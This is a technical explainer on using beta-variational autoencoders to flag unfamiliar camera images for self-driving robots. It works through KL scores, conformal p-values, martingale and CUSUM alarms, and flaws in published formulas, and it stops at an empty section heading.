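# Detecting unfamiliar camera images on robots with a beta-VAE: how the method works and where it fails

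## Why a camera-guided robot needs a novelty alarm, and what a beta-VAE is

A beta-variational autoencoder (beta-VAE) is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Robotics researchers use it as a safeguard for robots that steer by camera. They train it on the kind of images the robot already handles well and run it beside the steering network. If a new image produces abnormal numbers or a poor rebuilt copy, the system raises an alarm. The robot can then slow down, stop or hand over to another controller.

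Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, give a simple example of the failure such an alarm should catch. They trained DAVE-II, an Nvidia network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, on two scenes in the driving simulator CARLA. It steered accurately on a straight road when rain and brightness were within the training range. When they set precipitation to 60%, a value absent from training, the steering drifted and the car hit a side wall. In another run, brightness stayed at 20% for ten seconds and then jumped to 50%, and the steering went wrong from then on.

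DAVE-II gives no warning in either run. It outputs a steering value for a rain-streaked image just as it does for a clear one, with no measure of uncertainty. Ramakrishna and colleagues point out that with a separate warning, the car could have switched to a controller that relies on radar or lidar.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

An image is in-distribution if it resembles the networks' training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Statistically, the training images are draws from a probability distribution p(x) over possible images, and an OOD image comes from a different distribution. Nobody can write down p(x) for street scenes, so every practical detector replaces it with a score that a computer can calculate.

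Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the training data from the operational design domain, the set of conditions that engineers designed the system for. In their example of a traffic-sign recogniser, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside the domain, yet the model may never learn it. A novelty detector is built only from the training images, so ideally it reacts to both signs. It will also react to some harmless novelties that the steering network would have handled correctly, so an alarm does not always mean a steering error will follow.

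Images can become unfamiliar in more than one way. Hodge and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs, p(x), that leaves the right answer for each input, p(y|x), unchanged. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. "Semantic shift" covers changes in the labels, such as the arrival of a new class of object. These definitions suit classifiers better than steering networks, which output an angle and have no classes. For a robot, it is easier to distinguish a change of appearance (the same road in rain, darkness or glare) from a change of content (something new in the scene).

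Both kinds of change appear in the robot experiments, sometimes under the same name. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested scenes with too much rain or brightness, and a scene in ordinary weather on a new stretch of road, with unfamiliar buildings and traffic lights. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) used a Duckiebot, a miniature self-driving car, and counted an image as in-distribution when the lane ahead was clear, so an obstacle in the lane was a change of content. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) used the same type of robot but varied the brightness. Success at detecting one kind of change is weak evidence of success at detecting the other, because an obstacle alters one patch of the image while a change of light alters nearly every pixel.

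### How a variational autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image x̂. Training adjusts both until x̂ is close to x. Because the list is far shorter than the image, the networks cannot just copy pixels and have to rely on regularities the training images share.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder outputs a small probability distribution for each number in the list instead of a fixed value. These numbers are the latent variables. During training, one image passes through the following steps:

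1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent variable. With 30 latent variables, the number that Ramakrishna and colleagues settled on, 60 values stand in for the whole image.
2. The program draws a random value for each latent variable, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).
3. The decoder turns the drawn values into a reconstruction x̂.
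4. The training loss penalises the difference between x̂ and x. It also penalises the difference between each latent distribution and a fixed reference distribution called the prior, which is usually the standard normal.

The random draw in step 2 makes the code vary, so the decoder has to produce sensible images for a range of values around μ. Writing the draw as μ + σε keeps all the randomness in ε, which lets the training algorithm compute how a small change in μ or σ would affect the loss. The prior in step 4 keeps the codes together. *q-Space Novelty Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Vasilev, Golkov and colleagues, 2018) explains that without the prior, the model could learn to place every input in its own separate region of the latent space.

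The penalty for straying from the prior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For one latent variable with a normal distribution and a standard normal prior, it has an exact formula:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the result is 0. Moving μ to 2 while σ stays at 1 gives 2. With μ at 0, shrinking σ to 0.1 gives about 1.8, and widening it to 3 gives about 2.9. Any departure from the prior's mean or spread therefore raises the result. The total for an image is the sum over its latent variables.

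### What beta does

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a multiplier, beta, in front of the KL term. Training then maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the drawn values z. E is the average over the random draws. The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more faithful. If the decoder treats pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed variance, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the pixels of x and x̂. Setting β = 1 gives the original VAE, and a beta-VAE usually has β above 1.

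In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain the effect by treating each latent variable as a noisy communication channel. If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the decoder receives only noise. To send information, the encoder must spread the means of different images apart or shrink the variances, and both raise the KL term. Beta sets how heavily the loss penalizes that increase. When beta is high, the encoder uses its limited capacity for the information that most improves the reconstruction.

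They illustrated this with a simplified model that redrew small white shapes on a black background. They slowly raised the model's information capacity, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the shape's position. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. Position came first because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place ruins the pixel-by-pixel match.

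A higher beta also tends to produce disentanglement, in which each latent variable responds to one generative factor (a property of the scene, such as rain or brightness). Burgess and colleagues trained a standard VAE and a beta-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The standard VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while the beta-VAE used two. Disentanglement would be useful on a robot because a latent variable tied to rain could show that rain caused an alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues aim only for partial disentanglement, since full disentanglement is extremely hard to achieve with real-world images.

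Higgins and colleagues warn, however, that the narrow bottleneck discards fine detail, which makes reconstructions blurrier. At the extreme, according to *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), a high beta pulls all means towards 0 and all variances towards 1, and the code stops depending on the image. A detector that reads such a code cannot tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

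The point at which β becomes too high depends on the setup. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose 1.4 for their CARLA images and found the latent space uninformative at 1.9. These values can't be compared directly because β weights the KL term against a reconstruction term whose size depends on the number of pixels and on whether the program sums or averages over them. The best value also changes with the dataset and network design.

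### Two ways to raise the alarm

A VAE trained only on familiar images offers two measures of novelty, and Vasilev and colleagues spell out the reasoning behind each.

The reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the decoder's copy of it, usually the sum of squared pixel differences, ‖x − x̂‖². For this calculation, the decoder normally receives the means μ without the random noise, so the same image always gives the same error. The decoder was trained only on familiar images. If a new image shows an obstacle that was absent from training, the decoder should produce something closer to an empty road, which increases the error.

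The KL score applies the formula above to each new image to measure how far its code lies from the standard normal. Training pushed only the codes of familiar images towards that distribution, so we might expect unfamiliar images to land further out. Suppose that one latent variable tracks brightness, that familiar images have means between −1.5 and 1.5, and that σ is 0.3 throughout. Their KL values then run from about 0.7 to 1.9, while an image full of glare, with a mean of 4, would score about 8.7. The familiar images do not score zero, and they cannot if the latent variable is to carry any information, so a new image's score should be compared with theirs.

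Each measure can detect abnormal images that the other misses. Vasilev and colleagues note that if the bottleneck is too wide, the network may rebuild an abnormal input quite well, yet the input's code may still lie far from the standard normal distribution. But the training objective guarantees neither a poor reconstruction nor a distant code for abnormal inputs, since it constrains the network only on images like those in the training set.

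Robotics researchers have moved towards the KL score because it takes less computation and memory. It needs only the encoder on each frame, whereas reconstruction error needs both the encoder and the decoder. The Duckiebot detector in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* discards the decoder's weights after training, which is useful on a computer with 2 GB of memory. Ramakrishna and colleagues also argue that reconstruction is less robust for anomalies near the edge of the training distribution.

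### Measuring how well a detector works

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of OOD images whose scores exceed the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images whose scores exceed it. For example, four familiar images might score 1.0, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.2, and four rainy ones 1.7, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.5.

| Alarm above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
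|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 2.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 1.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more rainy images but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, called the AUROC (often just AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the rainy image scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score familiar images higher than OOD ones.

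A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. The car in the CARLA experiments processed 13 images a second, so a false positive rate of 1% per image means a false alarm about every eight seconds on average. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers write the requirement as a specific false positive rate at a specific true positive rate. Such frequent false alarms are also a reason to accumulate evidence over several frames before acting, which robot detectors do with conformal p-values, martingale scores and CUSUM.

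Some robot studies report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Ramakrishna and colleagues define both correctly in words but swap their formulas, so the precision and recall figures they report may also be swapped. Their F1-score is the same either way because it combines the two symmetrically.

### Where the method came from

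An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, detected anomalies with a VAE trained only on normal data. They replaced the plain reconstruction error with a "reconstruction probability". The program draws several codes for each input, and for each code the decoder returns a mean and a variance for every input value. The score is the average probability of the original input under those distributions, and a low score marks an anomaly. Unlike plain error, this score gives less weight to differences in pixels that vary a lot in normal data than to differences in pixels that are usually steady.

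Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE two years later. They listed novelty detection among the tasks that disentangled codes might help, but they did not build a detector. Vasilev and colleagues extended detection to the latent space. They trained VAEs on brain scans of healthy volunteers and looked for multiple sclerosis lesions in three patients, comparing many scores, including reconstruction error and the KL score.

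In their results, the KL score reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81 on the three patients, below the 0.84 to 0.88 of an older method that used no neural network. They also ran a test on handwritten digits, treating one digit as the novelty and training the network on the other nine. The KL score ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 and fell below chance for six of the ten digits. Reconstruction error did better, at 0.33 to 0.94, but also fell below chance for two. Measuring the distance between a new code and the nearest code of a normal example gave the strongest results. Nearly every method did poorly when the novelty was the digit 1, probably because other digits contain similar strokes and the network had in effect already learned to draw it.

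The method reached driving mainly through researchers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos of Vanderbilt combined a VAE with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that controls the rate of false alarms by ranking each new score against scores from held-back familiar data. They reported few false positives and short delays in a self-driving simulation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE* (2020), Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues from both universities tested a beta-VAE on real driving images from the nuScenes dataset. They found that its latent space was sensitive to changes in the generative factors.

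Ramakrishna and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They kept the KL score, even though it had performed poorly on digits, but computed it from only 5 of the 30 latent variables. They chose the 5 whose KL values varied most when rain or brightness changed in the training scenes.

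## From a single image to an alarm: the algorithm step by step

In the detector that Ramakrishna and colleagues built, engineers use labelled images at design time to choose a beta-VAE and a few of its latent variables. At run time, the detector uses a fixed series of calculations to convert each camera image into a novelty score, adds the evidence to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The numbers below come from their simulated car in CARLA unless marked as invented.

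### Sorting the images by factor

The team recorded 6,000 images in eight simulated drives, or scenes, of 750 images each. They used 4,000 for training and kept the other 2,000 as the calibration set, against which the detector later ranks new images. Calibration images must stay out of training because a network may encode its training images as more typical than other equally familiar images. Every new image would then look strange compared with the calibration set. The published pseudocode for the design search trains on the whole collection, so anyone rebuilding the detector should check that no calibration image was used to train the final network.

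The simulator supplies exact labels for each scene, such as the percentage of rain, the brightness and the stretch of road. The engineers use these labels to form partitions, groups of images in which one generative factor varies more than the others. A clustering program first looks for small groups in which only one factor changes, then merges all the groups for that factor. The CARLA car had two partitions:

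- The rain partition held three scenes, with precipitation at 5%, 40% and 50%.
- The brightness partition held three scenes, with brightness at 9%, 25% and 40%.

The separation was not perfect, because brightness in the rain scenes was either 0% or 10% and the scenes came from two different roads. Real driving datasets are harder to partition because their labels are coarser and several factors often change at once. A person has to set the thresholds for those datasets, such as the one between light and heavy traffic.

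### Choosing beta and the number of latent variables

The next step is to find a beta and a number of latent variables, n, that make individual latent variables respond to individual factors. That requires a measure of disentanglement. Ramakrishna and colleagues use the mutual information gap (MIG), which *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced. The ideal behind it, as *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) explains, is that exactly one latent variable encodes each factor. The formula is

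MIG = (1/|F|) Σ [I(L₁; f) − I(L₂; f)] / H(f)

The sum runs over the factors f in the set F, and |F| is the number of factors. H(f) is the entropy of the factor, which measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the image. I(L; f) is the mutual information between a latent variable and the factor, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. L₁ is the latent variable with the most information about f, and L₂ is the one with the second most.

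In an invented example, rain has three equally common levels, so its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. If the best latent variable carries 0.80 nats of information about rain and the second best carries 0.30, the gap is 0.50 nats. Rain then contributes 0.50/1.10, or about 0.46, compared with 1 for a perfect code.

MIG can be low because no latent variable carries much information about the factor, or because several carry a lot of it. Having several good rain variables would not harm a general alarm, since they would all change when it rained. It matters more when the system has to name the cause, because a rain variable may also respond to something else.

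Beta must be chosen by search because MIG typically peaks at an intermediate beta and collapses as beta rises further, as Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) report in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*. They analysed a simplified model with a linear encoder and decoder and normally distributed noise. Repeatedly applying the conditions that an optimum must satisfy shrank the encoder's response to the image towards zero for any beta above 1. Even the two most informative latent variables then carry almost no information, so the gap between them, which MIG measures, shrinks towards zero as well. Raising beta pushes deep networks in the same direction, though they don't necessarily collapse as soon as it passes 1.

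Each candidate pair of beta and n means training another network, so trying every pair is slow. Ramakrishna and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, a search method that learns from earlier tries:

1. The program picks a few pairs at random, trains a beta-VAE for each and computes its MIG.
2. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results. For each untried pair, the model gives a predicted MIG and an uncertainty.
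3. It picks the pair with the largest expected improvement over the best MIG so far. A pair can rank highly because its prediction is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.
4. It trains a network with that pair, computes the MIG, updates the model and returns to step 3.

The search ends after a set number of tries, or earlier if the program picks the same best pair three times in a row. The paper's formula for improvement subtracts the new value from the best one so far, which would suit a search for the lowest MIG. To maximize MIG, the formula has to subtract the best value so far from the new one.

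| Search method | Tries allowed | Time | Best MIG | n and beta chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair on a grid | 360 | 7.6 days | 0.0017 | 30 and 1.4 |
| Random pairs | 50 | 20 hours | 0.00032 | 40 and 1.5 |
| Bayesian optimization | 50 | 14 hours | 0.0018 | 30 and 1.4 |

Bayesian optimization found the same pair as the full grid search in about a thirteenth of the time. The two searches measured slightly different MIGs for that pair, which gives some idea of the noise. This noise can come from the mutual information estimate, which uses 500 random draws per latent variable and is averaged over five rounds, and from training, which is partly random. The chosen n of 30 is the smallest value in the search range of 30 to 200, so a smaller n might have scored higher.

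All of these MIGs are very small on a scale that runs to 1. The search picks the best available candidate, which may not be well disentangled.

### Choosing which latent variables to watch

With the network fixed, the engineers pick out the latent variables whose KL divergence responds most to rain or brightness. For each partition, the procedure is:

1. Take two successive images from a scene and compute the KL divergence of every latent variable for each image.
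2. For each latent variable, take the absolute difference between the two values.
3. Average these differences over all successive pairs in the scene.
4. Repeat for the other scenes in the partition, and compute how much the averages vary between scenes.
5. Rank the latent variables by this variance and keep the top few.

Suppose a latent variable has KL values of 0.50, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.70 in four successive frames. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.07 and 0.15, so the average is about 0.11. If the averages for the three rain scenes are 0.11, 0.30 and 0.52, their variance, about 0.04, is the latent variable's score for rain.

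Ramakrishna and colleagues kept four latent variables per partition, a number they chose by judgment:

| Partition | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | L2 (0.09) | L25 (0.06) | L0 (0.05) | L29 (0.02) |
| Brightness | L25 (0.16) | L0 (0.09) | L20 (0.07) | L2 (0.07) |

Merging the two lists gives the five detector latents that raise the general alarm: L0, L2, L20, L25 and L29. The top latent in each list becomes the reasoner latent for that factor, so L2 stands for rain and L25 for brightness. Each reasoner also responds to the other factor. L25 ranks second for rain, and L2 scores almost as high for brightness as for rain.

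The ranking rule can miss latent variables that track rain or brightness well. Each training scene holds its rain or brightness at one level, so the difference in KL between successive frames mostly reflects other things, such as the car's movement or individual streaks of rain. A latent variable with a KL of exactly 0.5 throughout the dim scene and 2.0 throughout the bright one would be an ideal brightness sensor, but it would rank last because its frame-to-frame differences are all zero. The rule finds latent variables whose KL changes more from frame to frame at some levels of a factor than at others. These may often be the variables that track the level, but the calculation doesn't ensure it. Comparing each latent variable's average KL between scenes would directly test whether it tracks the level.

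The paper also seems to mislabel the useful latent variables in its scatter plots. It places the informative ones near a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the uninformative ones further away. Burgess and colleagues treat latent variables as channels, and in that view one that stays at mean 0 and variance 1 transmits nothing. An earlier version of the work, *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks* by Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, correctly describes informative latent variables as having a high KL and uninformative ones as having a KL close to zero. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) reports measurements from a related type of VAE trained on handwritten digits. Seven of that VAE's 15 latent variables had an average KL of about 8, and the other eight averaged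 about 0.003. The mislabelling does not affect the choice of detector latents, which depends on changes in KL.

Without labels good enough to partition the data, the engineers can't compute MIG, so they have to choose beta and n using the ordinary training objective. They also can't rank the latent variables, so the detector has to use all of them.

### From an image to a novelty score

At run time, the program encodes each new image, computes the KL divergence of each detector latent, and averages these values to get the image's KL score.

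Suppose that a detector latent normally has μ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.9. Its KL is ½(0.04 + 0.9 − 1 − ln 0.9), or about 0.02. Heavy rain moves it to μ = 2 and σ² = 0.5, and its KL rises to ½(4 + 0.5 − 1 − ln 0.5), or about 2.10. If the other latent variables stay at 0.02, the score depends on how many of them the program averages:

- Over 5 latent variables, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.44.
- Over all 30, it rises from 0.02 to 0.09.

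The smaller rise would not matter if the other 25 latent variables never moved, because the next step only ranks the score against those of familiar images, and dividing every score by six leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters when they fluctuate for reasons unrelated to rain. Suppose each latent variable's KL varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over 5 then has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the rain adds 0.41, or 1.9 standard deviations. The average over 30 has a standard deviation of 0.09, but the rain adds only 0.07, or 0.8 standard deviations, so many ordinary images would score as high.

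Leaving out latent variables can also make the detector miss novelties. The team chose the five for their response to rain and brightness, so a novelty that affects only the other 25 would not change the score.

Only the encoder has to run on the robot. Cai and Koutsoukos, who devised the run-time chain that Ramakrishna and colleagues adapted, scored images by reconstruction error, which also requires the decoder. Their VAE detector draws several codes for each image and decodes each one. On a desktop computer, this took about 37 milliseconds per image with 10 codes and about 75 with 20. The 20-code version was too slow for the camera in their emergency-braking test, which delivered an image every 50 milliseconds.

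### From a score to a p-value

The program next ranks the KL score against those of the 2,000 calibration images, which it has computed and stored in advance. The conformal p-value is the share of calibration images with a score at least as high:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (number of calibration images)

If 100 of the 2,000 score at least as high, p is 0.05. Only high scores count as strange, so an image whose code lies unusually close to the standard normal gets a p-value near 1 and is treated as familiar.

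The ranking also makes the thresholds in later steps easier to reuse, because p-values run from 0 to 1 whatever the scale of the KL scores. The earlier version of the detector read nine latent variables and the newer one reads five, but both use the same alarm settings.

The published formula has a flaw. If the new image scores higher than every calibration image, p is exactly 0, and the next step breaks down. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the standard form, which adds one to the top and bottom:

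p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (1 + number of calibration images)

The extra one counts the new image itself, which always scores at least as high as itself. With 2,000 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value becomes 1/2001, or about 0.0005. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) makes the same point about a related family of tests, that a finite sample can show that a result is rare but not that its probability is zero. The 2022 journal version of the detector still has the uncorrected formula.

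If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the corrected p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower, and likewise for any other level. Bates and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. A robot has just one calibration set, and if that set happens to contain too few high-scoring images, the p-values will be too low on every drive.

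### From p-values to a martingale score

The detector uses a statistic called a martingale to check whether low p-values persist, because an alarm at every low p-value would go off far too often.

Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, explain a martingale as a betting game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will be low. Each p-value multiplies the capital by

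ε p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily the player bets on very low values. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and 0.05 multiplies it by 2.2. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Familiar images should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages exactly 1, so the player has no way to profit on average. A large capital is evidence that the images are not familiar.

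Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so the program averages the final capital over all of them. This gives the martingale score M for the last 20 frames:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε − 1) dε

The symbol ∏ means that the program multiplies the 20 terms together. The result depends only on the product of the p-values, so their order makes no difference. If A is the sum of −ln pᵢ over the window, the formula becomes

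M = ∫₀¹ ε²⁰ e^(A(1 − ε)) dε

and when A is above about 40, a good approximation is

ln M ≈ A + ln(20!) − 21 ln A

Twenty p-values of 0.05 give A = 59.9 and ln M = 16.3, while twenty of 0.01 give A = 92.1 and ln M = 39.5. Twenty p-values of 0.5 give ln M of about −2.1. The program uses the logarithm because M quickly becomes very large.

A single frame with a p-value of zero can trigger the alarm by itself. As *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) notes, the betting function has no upper limit. At p = 0 it is infinite for every ε below 1, so one odd frame, perhaps showing an unusual road sign, can make M infinite for as long as it stays in the window. The corrected formula prevents this. With it, one frame at the lowest possible p-value among nineteen others at 0.5 gives a ln M of about −1.3, far too low to trigger an alarm.

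If a martingale runs from the start and never discards a frame, Ville's inequality guarantees that its capital has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C on familiar data. Fedorova and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest 20 or 100 as convenient levels for rejecting the assumption that nothing has changed. The guarantee does not cover the robot's version, which keeps only the last 20 frames and effectively starts over at each new frame. Successive camera frames also resemble each other, so one unusual view can produce a run of low p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos chose a short window for this reason, warning that over a long drive the martingale would keep growing even on familiar images.

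Using the same calibration set for every frame creates another dependence between the p-values, but a weak one. Bates and colleagues studied this effect in Fisher's combination test, which also depends only on the product of the p-values. When there are three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes an actual rate of 20.5%. For 20 frames and 2,000 calibration images, their formula gives an actual rate of about 5.1%.

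### From the martingale score to an alarm

The last step is a CUSUM, a running total S that starts at zero. At each frame, the program updates it:

new S = max(0, old S + ln M − ω)

The algorithm subtracts the weight ω from the total at every frame, so S grows only while ln M is above ω. The max keeps S from falling below zero, so a long run of familiar images can't offset later evidence of unfamiliar ones. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold τ. For the detector latents, Ramakrishna and colleagues set ω = 14 and τ = 100 after observing the false alarms in several trial runs.

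Separate copies of the whole chain, from KL score to CUSUM, run on the reasoner latents with stricter settings of ω = 18 and τ = 130. The table shows how both versions of the chain respond if every p-value in the window is the same and S starts at zero.

| Every p-value | ln M | Detector total per frame | Detector alarm | Reasoner alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.1 | stays at 0 | never | never |
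| 0.05 | 16.3 | +2.3 | frame 44 | never |
| 0.01 | 39.5 | +25.5 | frame 4 | frame 7 |
| 0.0005 (1/2001) | 88.9 | +74.9 | frame 2 | frame 2 |

At 13 frames a second, 44 frames take 3.4 seconds and 4 frames take 0.3. The difference is this large because ω, the weight of 14, is subtracted from ln M, so a ln M of 16.3 adds only 2.3 to the total. The total starts to grow only when the geometric mean of the p-values in the window is below about 0.06, or about 0.044 for the reasoners. Moderately unusual images can therefore continue indefinitely without an alarm, or can raise the general alarm without any named cause.

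A weight of 14 corresponds to an M of about 1.2 million, far above the 20 or 100 that Fedorova and colleagues suggest. This high setting probably compensates for the similarity between neighbouring frames, which makes large martingale scores much more common than the betting game implies.

These calculations use natural logarithms, but the paper does not state the base. With base-10 logarithms, twenty p-values of 0.05 would give 7.1, and the total would never rise. Twenty p-values of 0.01 would give 17.1, and the alarm would come at frame 32 instead of frame 4. Anyone copying the published settings needs to check the base in the code.

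The table also assumes that the window is already full of low p-values. When heavy rain starts suddenly, the window still holds up to 19 familiar frames. If those have p-values of 0.5 and the rainy frames have 0.01, ln M first passes 14 at the eleventh rainy frame, and the alarm comes at about the nineteenth. Even if every rainy frame has the lowest possible p-value, the alarm takes about 13 frames, or one second. That is close to the average delay of 12.6 frames the team measured in simulation. A shorter window or lower settings would make the alarm faster but cause more false alarms.

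Part of the delay comes from smoothing the evidence twice. Ramakrishna and colleagues use a sliding window of frames and a CUSUM together, so each frame influences 20 successive values of M, all of which go into the CUSUM's total. Cai and Koutsoukos used only one of the two in each of their detectors. Their VAE detector computed a martingale from several reconstructions of a single image and fed it to a CUSUM. Their other detector, based on a different kind of network, used a sliding window and compared the martingale directly with a threshold. It had no CUSUM because the window already combined several frames.

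The same arrangement also delays the end of an alarm. If S has reached 400 by the time the window holds only familiar images again, it falls by about 16 per frame and takes another 19 frames to drop below 100. Cai and Koutsoukos recommend resetting the total to zero after an alarm. They also suggest filling the window with random p-values when the robot starts up, since it has no previous frames.

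### Naming the cause and handing over control

The program combines the detector's alarm with those of the reasoners:

- If the detector and the rain reasoner both raise an alarm, it attributes the novelty to rain. Brightness works the same way.
- If both reasoners raise an alarm, it names both factors.
- If only the detector does, it concludes that something else has changed, such as the road.

Using one beta-VAE for all factors takes fewer computing resources than training a separate network for each, which Ramakrishna and colleagues used as a comparison. But the program can only identify factors that had a partition at design time. When two factors tend to occur together, one latent variable may respond to both, and the program then has to attribute the alarm to both.

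The results go to a decision manager, a small program that chooses which controller steers the car. When the detector's alarm is on, the manager switches from DAVE-II, the camera-based steering network, to CARLA's autopilot. The autopilot steers with information taken directly from the simulator, so rain and glare can't affect it. No physical robot has such a backup. In this experiment, the identified cause of the alarm did not affect the choice of controller. The team suggests that it could in future. For example, the manager could switch to a less autonomous controller in heavy traffic.

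### The separate test for sudden change

The detector runs a second test, meant to show whether the current image differs from the ones just before it. Ramakrishna and colleagues include it because a sudden change in conditions can raise the risk of a collision.

The test uses the same five detector latents but no p-values, martingale or calibration set. The program averages the KL scores of the last 20 frames and feeds the result into another CUSUM, with a weight of 0.75 and a threshold of 1.2. Suppose the KL score has been steady at 0.5 and jumps to 1.25 when the car drives into glare. The 20-frame average rises by 0.0375 per frame and passes 0.75 at the seventh frame. The CUSUM total passes the threshold of 1.2 at the fifteenth frame.

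However, the calculation compares the recent average with a fixed level of 0.75, not with an earlier stretch of the drive, so it does not really measure change. A jump from 0.1 to 0.6 would never raise the alarm, while a steady score of 0.8 would raise it in about two seconds. The test works as intended only if familiar scenes reliably score below 0.75 and the changes that matter push the score above it. Its settings are also in KL units, so they have to be tuned again for every new network. Subtracting the average of an earlier window from the recent average would come closer to the stated aim.

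## What theory says about missed and false alarms

Every step after the encoder relies on unfamiliar images getting higher KL scores than familiar ones. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* assumes this, although training includes no unfamiliar images.

### What a high KL score means

The KL term is easier to interpret as an average over all familiar images. Let q(z) be the pooled distribution of their codes, which we would get by repeatedly picking a familiar image at random and drawing a code from its latent distribution. For any image x and code z,

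log [q(z|x) / p(z)] = log [q(z|x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z)]

because the two q(z) terms cancel. Averaging over the familiar images and their codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is the mutual information between an image and its code, and the second is the divergence of the pooled codes from the prior. *Deep Dive into Semi-Supervised ELBO for Improving Classification Performance* (2021) derives this split line by line for a discrete latent variable, and *ED-VAE* (2024) uses it to rewrite the VAE's training objective.

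The second term cannot be negative, so the average KL is at least as large as the mutual information. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) uses this bound to study how much information a VAE's code carries about its input. If the pooled codes stay close to the prior, a high average KL means that the code is informative. It does not indicate novelty, because the average covers only familiar images.

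Suppose a detector has one latent variable, σ² is 0.09 for every familiar image, and the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.91. The pooled codes then match the prior exactly, so all of the average KL of 1.20 nats is information about the image. A familiar image with a mean of 2 scores 2.75, and about one familiar image in 28 has a mean at least that far from 0. Images with a mean of 0 get the lowest score, 0.75. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image a mean of 0 and the usual variance, the detector ranks it among the most familiar images.

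Training does nothing to prevent this, because two encoders whose outputs match on every training image have the same loss, even if one maps foggy images far from the prior and the other maps them to its centre.

### Arguments about where unfamiliar images land

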